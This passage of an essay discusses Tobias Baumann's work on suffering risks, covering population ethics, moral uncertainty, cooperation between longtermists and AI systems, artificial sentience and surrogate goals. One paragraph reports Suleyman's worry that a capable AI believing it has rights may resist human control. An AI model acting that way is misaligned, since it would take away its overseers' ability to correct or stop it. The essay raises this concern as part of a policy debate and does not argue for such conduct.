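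Even if an s-risk has a one in a thousand chance of happening, one person's work might have only a one in a billion chance of preventing it, so someone choosing a career may be relying on a tiny probability after all. Baumann responds by limiting how much he relies on the calculation. He concluded in 2020 that he would endorse moderate versions of all three premises but not strong ones, and that further work on s-risks was valuable but "not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". In the table above, preventing the worst future was better by three orders of magnitude, so he must give a lot of weight to what such models leave out.

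### The N-ratio and the E-ratio

Baumann's three futures differ only in how much suffering they contain, but most people also care about how much happiness there will be. In the 2020 session he discussed this using two numbers from David Althaus, with whom he has written about malevolent leaders. In Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, the N-ratio is how many units of happiness a person thinks it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. The E-ratio is how many units of happiness the person expects the future to contain for each unit of suffering.

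By a person's own standards, the future is good on balance if their E-ratio is higher than their N-ratio. Suppose two people both have an E-ratio of 100, but the first has an N-ratio of 1 and the second has an N-ratio of 1,000. The first values 100 units of happiness combined with 1 unit of suffering at 100 − 1 = 99, while the second values the same combination at 100 − 1,000 = −900. They agree about what will happen, but the first has a strong reason to ensure that humanity survives, while the second has more reason to work on making the future less bad.

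Althaus proposes estimating N-ratios with thought experiments. In one, you say how many people would have to live in a utopia for you to create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. He warns that the answers will depend on the wording and on the kind of suffering. Someone might demand many years of happiness in return for a minute of torture but accept a week of depression for an hour of happiness. He also doubts that there are objective units of happiness or suffering, so an N-ratio of 1,000 means little unless we know what the person was comparing.

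Baumann has a different reservation. He thinks we should compare how much suffering we could prevent with how much happiness we could create, not just how much of each the future will contain. Suppose a future has 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and a year's work could either add 0.01 units of happiness or prevent 0.05 units of suffering. Even someone with an N-ratio of 1, who thinks this future is wonderful, should prevent the suffering. If the same work could prevent only a millionth of a unit of suffering, even someone with an N-ratio of 1,000, who thinks this future is terrible, should add the happiness. Being optimistic or pessimistic about the future is therefore not enough to decide whether to work on s-risks.

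Baumann thinks that values explain more of the disagreement about s-risks than factual beliefs do. He said in the 2020 session that many people who prioritise reducing suffering accept some of the arguments for optimism. He thought that someone with his factual beliefs and William MacAskill's values "would probably not consider s-risks a top priority", though they would still give them some concern. This limits his argument that total utilitarians should worry about s-risks too, because even if they shared his view of the facts, they would probably not have enough reason to put s-risks first.

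MacAskill's more recent work might narrow the gap. In *Against Maxipok* (2026), he and Guive Assadi argue that reducing existential risk shouldn't be the overriding priority for people who want to improve the long-term future. They write that goodness may have an upper limit, while badness "almost certainly isn't bounded below". If they are right, a large enough catastrophe could be worse than the best possible future is good, even for someone who weighs ordinary happiness and suffering equally. Whether that person should focus on s-risks would still depend on how likely and how preventable such a catastrophe is.

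### Artificial minds

AI matters to Baumann's argument mainly because it could make it very easy to create huge numbers of sentient beings, though none of the three premises is about AI and an s-risk could come from animal farming alone. In his 2017 introduction, Baumann compared the creation of artificial minds with factory farming. Like farmed animals, these minds could be profitable to create and have no say in how people treat them, but they would be much easier to multiply. Rozas reports an example from the book in which scientists run experiments on vast numbers of artificial beings because this is the cheapest way to get accurate results.

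People might also fail to notice the suffering. Baumann points out that artificial minds would probably be very alien to us, that there is no reliable test for sentience, and that many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise sentience in animals for thousands of years. The suffering might even occur in systems that people don't think of as minds. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of "mindcrime", in which a superintelligent AI harms sentient beings that it simulates in its own thoughts. Useful parts of a program might also work so much like the pain-producing parts of our brains that they suffer.

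The comparison with farming is convincing as an account of how people might behave, but there is far better evidence that pigs can suffer than that software can. In *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, a podcast interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 2 March 2023, Baumann compared artificial sentience to underwater cities, which are possible in principle but which people may never build. He would not confidently predict whether artificial sentience will come about.

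Baumann thought the language models of the time were probably not sentient. In animals, pain and pleasure evolved because they are useful for learning, and predicting the next word seemed quite different to him. He admitted that this difference proves nothing, since biological evolution is the only example we have of sentience arising. He also thought AI systems were rather unlikely to become sentient within 20 or 30 years if progress was "not too rapid" and continued roughly as before.

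Progress has since sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed data from 13 OpenAI models for the AI evaluation group METR. The data measure each model's error in predicting unseen text from OpenAI's own code. On the logarithmic scale they used, this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

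Baumann's condition therefore no longer seems to hold, and his 2023 forecast is not much of a guide to the next few decades. A model could get much better at predicting text without feeling anything, so this doesn't show that sentience is close. Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results. Reinforcement learning is a little closer than next-word prediction to the way animals learn from pleasure and pain, though a model need not feel anything when it receives a numerical reward.

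AI companies now disagree publicly about how to deal with this uncertainty. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote in the document it uses to train its Claude models that it was not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, criticised this approach in September in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026). He says that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that consciousness very likely requires a living body. He argues that Claude's uncertainty about its own moral status is not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trained Claude on a document that expresses it. He also fears that people may be unable to control a highly capable AI that believes it has rights.

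*Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told users in October not to treat its models cruelly. The policy doesn't explicitly mention model welfare, according to *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026), so we can infer little from it about whether the company thinks Claude can suffer.

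Baumann's 2023 remarks support parts of both Suleyman's position and Anthropic's. He thought gut feelings were a poor guide to whether a program is conscious, since people are more likely to care about a system that sounds human or sits inside a cute robot. This fits well with Suleyman's point about Claude's training. Baumann also worried that too many false alarms would make the idea of AI sentience seem ludicrous to AI researchers, who might then ignore a system that really was sentient. But he thought nobody knew whether such systems would be sentient, so he wanted people to emphasise the uncertainty and take some precautions. This is closer to Anthropic's position than to Suleyman's flat denial.

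Suleyman's worry about control is mainly an objection to training models to think of themselves as possible moral patients. He complains that Anthropic does this, but a company could forbid users to be cruel to its models without training the models this way. His worry also doesn't settle whether AIs can suffer, since an AI could be both dangerous and sentient.

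## How moral uncertainty and cooperation shape his AI priorities

Baumann is about as cautious about ethics as he is about whether software can suffer. In the Sentientism interview, while discussing people who want humanity to stop having children so that nobody suffers, he said it was important to keep "a degree of humility and pluralism about values" and not to become fanatical about one specific thing. Fanaticism here means pursuing a single value regardless of everything else people care about. This is different from the fanaticism about tiny probabilities that Rozas criticises.

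### Priorities without a formal rule

In his 2020 essay on the case for s-risks, Baumann draws on cluster thinking, which means weighing many separate arguments, including fairly weak ones, instead of relying on one chain of reasoning. He isn't sure this approach counts against working on s-risks, since there are several separate arguments on each side. He also warns against belief digitisation, the habit of treating a plausible assumption as certain. If his three premises are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 per cent.

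None of this is a formal rule for handling moral uncertainty. Philosophers have proposed several. One is to act on the moral view you find most credible. Another is to score each action on every view, multiply each score by your confidence in that view, and choose the action with the highest total.

Acting on the view you find most credible can give very different results from adding up each view's scores, weighted by your confidence in it. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident in the procreation asymmetry and 40 per cent confident in classical utilitarianism, and you can either prevent a million miserable lives or create a trillion happy ones. If you act on the most credible view, you prevent the misery. If you add up the weighted scores, the happy lives get 0.4 × 1 trillion = 400 billion and preventing the misery gets about a million, so you create the happy lives even though you think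 utilitarianism is probably wrong. The sum also assumes that both views measure value on the same scale, which is hard to justify.

In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) wrote that people with other priorities might support work on s-risks for reasons of moral uncertainty and cooperation, especially if it takes few resources or they are well placed to do it. He added that suffering-focused people might help to reduce extinction risk for the same reasons. Moral uncertainty is a reason to help because the other view might be correct. Even someone who is sure that it is wrong has a reason to cooperate, because the other side may help in return.

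### Common ground between longtermists

In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) applied this attitude to a dispute within effective altruism. Some longtermists mainly want to prevent extinction or the collapse of civilisation so that humanity can flourish, while others mainly want to prevent astronomical suffering. He thought longtermists tended to discuss only their disagreements, and he set out four aims that almost all of them share.

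The first is better values. Most longtermists in the movement want people to be impartially altruistic, to care about all sentient beings and to consider future generations. Baumann points out that these views are uncommon in wider society, so the two groups have more in common with each other than either has with most people.

He also wants compromise to replace conflict. A war between great powers could make extinction, the collapse of civilisation and s-risks more likely. Better technology often makes compromise easier. His example is cultured meat, which could spare animals without requiring anyone to change their diet.

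The third aim is foresight and prudence. Baumann wants careful moral reflection to guide the future, instead of "blind economic forces or Darwinian competition". His prime example is work on the safety and governance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. But people who agree on the need for AI safety could still disagree considerably about what counts as safe. For example, an AI that always obeyed its owners might not endanger humanity's survival but still run factory farms very efficiently.

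Finally, he wants a better political system. Past totalitarian regimes were temporary and confined to part of the world, but he thinks a stable global dictatorship may become possible. He finds the prospect particularly worrying if the dictatorship's leaders are malevolent. Preventing such a regime would help people who want a flourishing future as well as people who want less suffering.

In the question session later that year, Baumann said he increasingly thought that "x-risk vs s-risk" was perhaps a false dichotomy. When someone asked what success would look like, he described a society with stable ways of reaching compromises and some moral concern for all sentient beings, though he said this concern need not be entirely suffering-focused. If people who care about animals can bargain with people who want meat, a modest amount of concern might be enough to get animals out of farms.

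### When sharing pays

To illustrate what common ground requires, suppose two funders can each back one project. Preventing extinction is worth 10 to the first funder and 0 to the second, while work on s-risks is worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. A shared project, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship, is worth 7 to both. Each funder counts the value of both funded projects, whoever pays for them.

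| | Second funder backs s-risk work | Second funder backs shared work |
|---|---|---|
| First funder backs extinction prevention | 11 and 10 | 17 and 7 |
| First funder backs shared work | 8 and 17 | 14 and 14 |

If the two funders choose separately, each will back its favourite project, and they end up with 11 and 10. If they fund two shared projects instead, they get 14 each. This works even if the shared project is neither funder's first choice, which matters because the best way to secure a happy future is unlikely to also be the best way to reduce suffering.

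The result depends on how much the shared work achieves. Both funders do at least as well by sharing only if each shared project is worth 5.5 or more. If each were worth 5, both funders would get 10, and the first would have done better with separate projects. Baumann thinks it is "not clear how tractable" efforts to improve politics are, and in the essay he sets aside the tractability of spreading better values. A project that everybody approves of could easily be worth 2.

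The funders may also need an agreement to choose shared work. With the numbers in the table, each funder gains 3 by switching from shared work to its favourite project, whatever the other does. Shared work would have to be worth more than 10 for both to choose it without a promise from the other. People with different values may therefore need to trust one another as well as recognise their common ground.

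### Extinction and antinatalism

Baumann's list does not include survival. He writes that many value systems have an interest in preventing extinction, but not necessarily all suffering-focused ones. Extinction would prevent all later human happiness, but also any suffering that people would have gone on to cause or experience. Someone who gives far more weight to suffering may therefore not want to spend money on making a long future more likely. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, makes the general point that measures to reduce one risk may increase another.

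Baumann does not conclude that suffering-focused people should oppose work to prevent human extinction. He says he doesn't regard this work as "uncooperative", and that preventing nuclear war, for example, might also make global politics more stable. A person can also give reducing suffering the highest priority and still value humanity's survival for other reasons. He suggests that human survival might even reduce suffering if aliens with worse values would otherwise settle the same parts of space. This argument is very speculative, since nobody knows whether aliens exist or what they would value.

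Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring new people into existence. If everybody acted on it, humanity would die out and could no longer cause an s-risk. In the Sentientism interview, Baumann called this the "most nuclear option of all" and said he didn't think it would achieve much. He expected it to cause an enormous backlash, which would harm other efforts to reduce suffering, and he thought there were far more effective ways to prevent s-risks. He noted that some versions of antinatalism assume that only suffering matters.

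The practical objection is strong. Antinatalists are unlikely to persuade everyone, and the people who ignored them would still shape the future, possibly with less concern for suffering than before. But an antinatalist could accept this and still say that an empty world would be better.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the procreation asymmetry, at least, does not lead to that conclusion. The asymmetry seems to lead there because continuing to have children creates some miserable lives, which make things worse, and some happy lives, which don't make things better. Rhys Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper uses three possible populations to explain the reply.

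| | Poppy | Diego | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

According to the asymmetry, B is neither better nor worse than A. The two can't be equally good either. If they were, adding a slightly good life and adding an excellent one would both be as good as adding nobody, and so as good as each other, which is absurd. Philosophers therefore call A and B incommensurate.

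C looks worse than A, since it adds Diego's slightly bad life and only a happy life to set against it. But C also seems better than B, because Eva gains 4 and Diego loses only 2. If C were worse than A, B would be worse still, but according to the asymmetry, B is not worse than A. So C can't be worse than A. The philosopher John Broome calls this effect "greedy neutrality", because the neutral value of creating happy lives can cancel out some of the badness of creating miserable ones. Broome finds greedy neutrality unacceptable and rejects the asymmetry.

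The argument is less helpful to someone who gives suffering extra weight. At an exchange rate of *k*, B is worth 7 and C is worth 10 − *k*, so C is better than B only if *k* is less than 3. Baumann presumably has a higher rate in mind. Mogensen could restore the argument for any finite *k* by making Eva much happier in C. But if Diego's suffering were so severe that no amount of happiness could outweigh it, C would never be better than B, and the argument would fail.

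Greedy neutrality is also a problem for anyone who worries about s-risks. If enough happy lives can neutralise the badness of Diego's life, a vast future might not be worse than an empty one even if it contained a great many people like him.

### Cooperation between AI systems

Baumann also works on cooperative AI, where the parties are learning systems rather than people with different values trying to agree on what to do. Success in one kind of cooperation doesn't guarantee success in the other. For example, two companies' AI systems might reach an excellent deal over feed for factory farms even though the animals had no part in the negotiation.

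The technical work matters to him because threats and escalating conflicts between powerful agents are one way an s-risk could come about. In his University College London thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) argues that intelligence does not automatically lead to cooperation. People are intelligent and still fight wars, partly because they disagree about what is fair or can't commit to agreements.

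He proposes that learning systems should reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, whenever a stable one exists. This standard is deliberately weak. In the funders' table, the result of 11 and 10 fails it because both funders would prefer 14. The other three results meet it, including the two in which one funder gets 17 by taking advantage of the other. Agents that agree to avoid waste may therefore still fight over who gets the larger share.

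Cooperation can also be partial. In the thesis, Baumann describes an agent that gives the other side's reward a weight between 0 and 1 and tries to match the weight the other side gives to the agent's reward. If the two funders behaved like this, the first would choose shared work at any weight above 0.43 and the second at any weight above 0.5, so neither would have to care about the other's values as much as its own. Baumann proposed experiments on this method but did not report any.

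In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor had already tested another way to get learning systems to cooperate. Two simple programs played games in which each could cooperate or defect. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. The games differed in the scores when only one defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0, so defecting scored more whatever the other player did. In Chicken, the defector got 3.5 and the cooperator got 2, so defecting was better only against a cooperator. In Stag Hunt, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got 0, so defecting was better only against another defector.

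The researchers then added a planning agent, a third program that could give each player up to 3 extra points or take up to 3 away. Its goal was to maximise the players' combined score in the original game, without counting these adjustments. The adjustments could affect that score only by changing what the players learned, so the planning agent calculated how they would alter each player's next learning step. It then changed the adjustments to raise the combined score after that step.

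The table gives the average probability that both players cooperated after 4,000 rounds, and again after another 4,000 rounds without the planning agent.

| Game | Never had a planning agent | With the planning agent | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt because neither player could gain by being the first to defect. In the other games, players still needed the threat of intervention to keep cooperating, but that threat became easy to maintain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planning agent first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which by then was so rare that the agent hardly ever had to act.

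These players were extremely simple, each with one adjustable number that set how often it cooperated, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The planning agent also had access to their internal settings, which real rivals would have reason to hide. When Baumann and colleagues made it estimate the expected scores from play instead of using exact values, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61.3 per cent. The method also requires someone with the authority to reward and punish the players, and conflicts between states often lack such an authority.

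### What he recommends, and who disagrees

In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) gives AI a fairly modest place among his priorities. He writes that transformative AI "may or may not be an exceptionally important lever" for shaping the long-term future. To the extent that it is, he favours technical and governance work to stop conflicts between AI systems from escalating. He thinks the best governance work may have little direct connection to AI and could include improving international relations. He also suggests research on how to keep laws against extortion effective when the parties are nations, multinational companies or entirely new kinds of agents. He excludes attempts to halt all technological progress because they would be too difficult or provoke too much opposition.

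His most unusual proposal is to give AI systems surrogate goals. Suppose an extortionist could threaten to torture people whom an AI protects. The AI's designers might also make it care just as much about preserving a worthless digital file. Threatening the file would then be as effective as threatening the people, but nobody would suffer if the extortionist carried out the threat. The designers would have to ensure that the AI really cared about the file and that extortionists preferred to target it, and neither seems easy.

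The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that s-risks are the best thing to work on. In Baumann's question session, Vollmer summarised a podcast interview with Christiano. According to Vollmer, Christiano thought s-risks seemed less tractable than alignment, but also expressed some enthusiasm for work on s-risks. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Baumann said in the same session that s-risks might turn out to be too unlikely or too distant for anyone to do much about them now, though he believed neither at the time.

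His main response to this uncertainty is capacity building, developing the knowledge and community that would let people act better later. In 2023 he told Sentientism that perhaps the answer to what anyone can do about s-risks was more research, and admitted that this might feel a bit unsatisfactory. That answer is reasonable if good opportunities will come later, but if the design of AI systems in the next few years largely settles what happens afterwards, a community that is still preparing will be too late to influence it.

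In 2020 Baumann suggested that people with a strong drive to reduce suffering and a talent for abstract reasoning about the future arguably have a comparative advantage in working on s-risks. But one can argue that reducing the s-risks that come directly from AI requires a detailed understanding of how developers build and train AI systems, which alignment researchers are much more likely to have than people who came to s-risks through moral philosophy.

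This objection seems right about surrogate goals and similar technical proposals, but it is weaker against his work on politics and values. It also doesn't mean ordinary alignment research is enough. An AI with almost the right goals might create vast numbers of sentient beings and treat them badly, while one with entirely alien goals might create none. Alignment researchers would need to look for these dangers deliberately, and suffering-focused people could help by pointing them out.

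Baumann favours widening moral concern, another disputed priority, but he warns that campaigning for it could provoke a lasting backlash or a severe conflict. Concern can also be harmful, for instance if people who love wild animals spread them to other planets without considering how much they would suffer there. And extortionists can only threaten what their victims care about, so they might have more to threaten in a more compassionate world.

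Rozas finds the worry about backfiring controversial, because the scenarios in which wider concern does harm seem much less plausible than those in which it does much good. That may be true, but the size of the harm also matters. A 90 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of suffering reduces expected suffering by 9 units, while a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 units increases it by 100. Nobody knows the real figures, but anyone who accepts Baumann's focus on the worst cases can't dismiss a danger just because it is unlikely.

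Baumann's remedy is to promote suffering-focused ethics alongside concern for more kinds of beings, so that people who care about animals or artificial minds also give priority to preventing their suffering. This is harder to reconcile with his search for common ground. People who want a large and happy future have reason to welcome wider moral concern, but they may campaign against suffering-focused ethics in response, and the two sides' spending could then cancel out.
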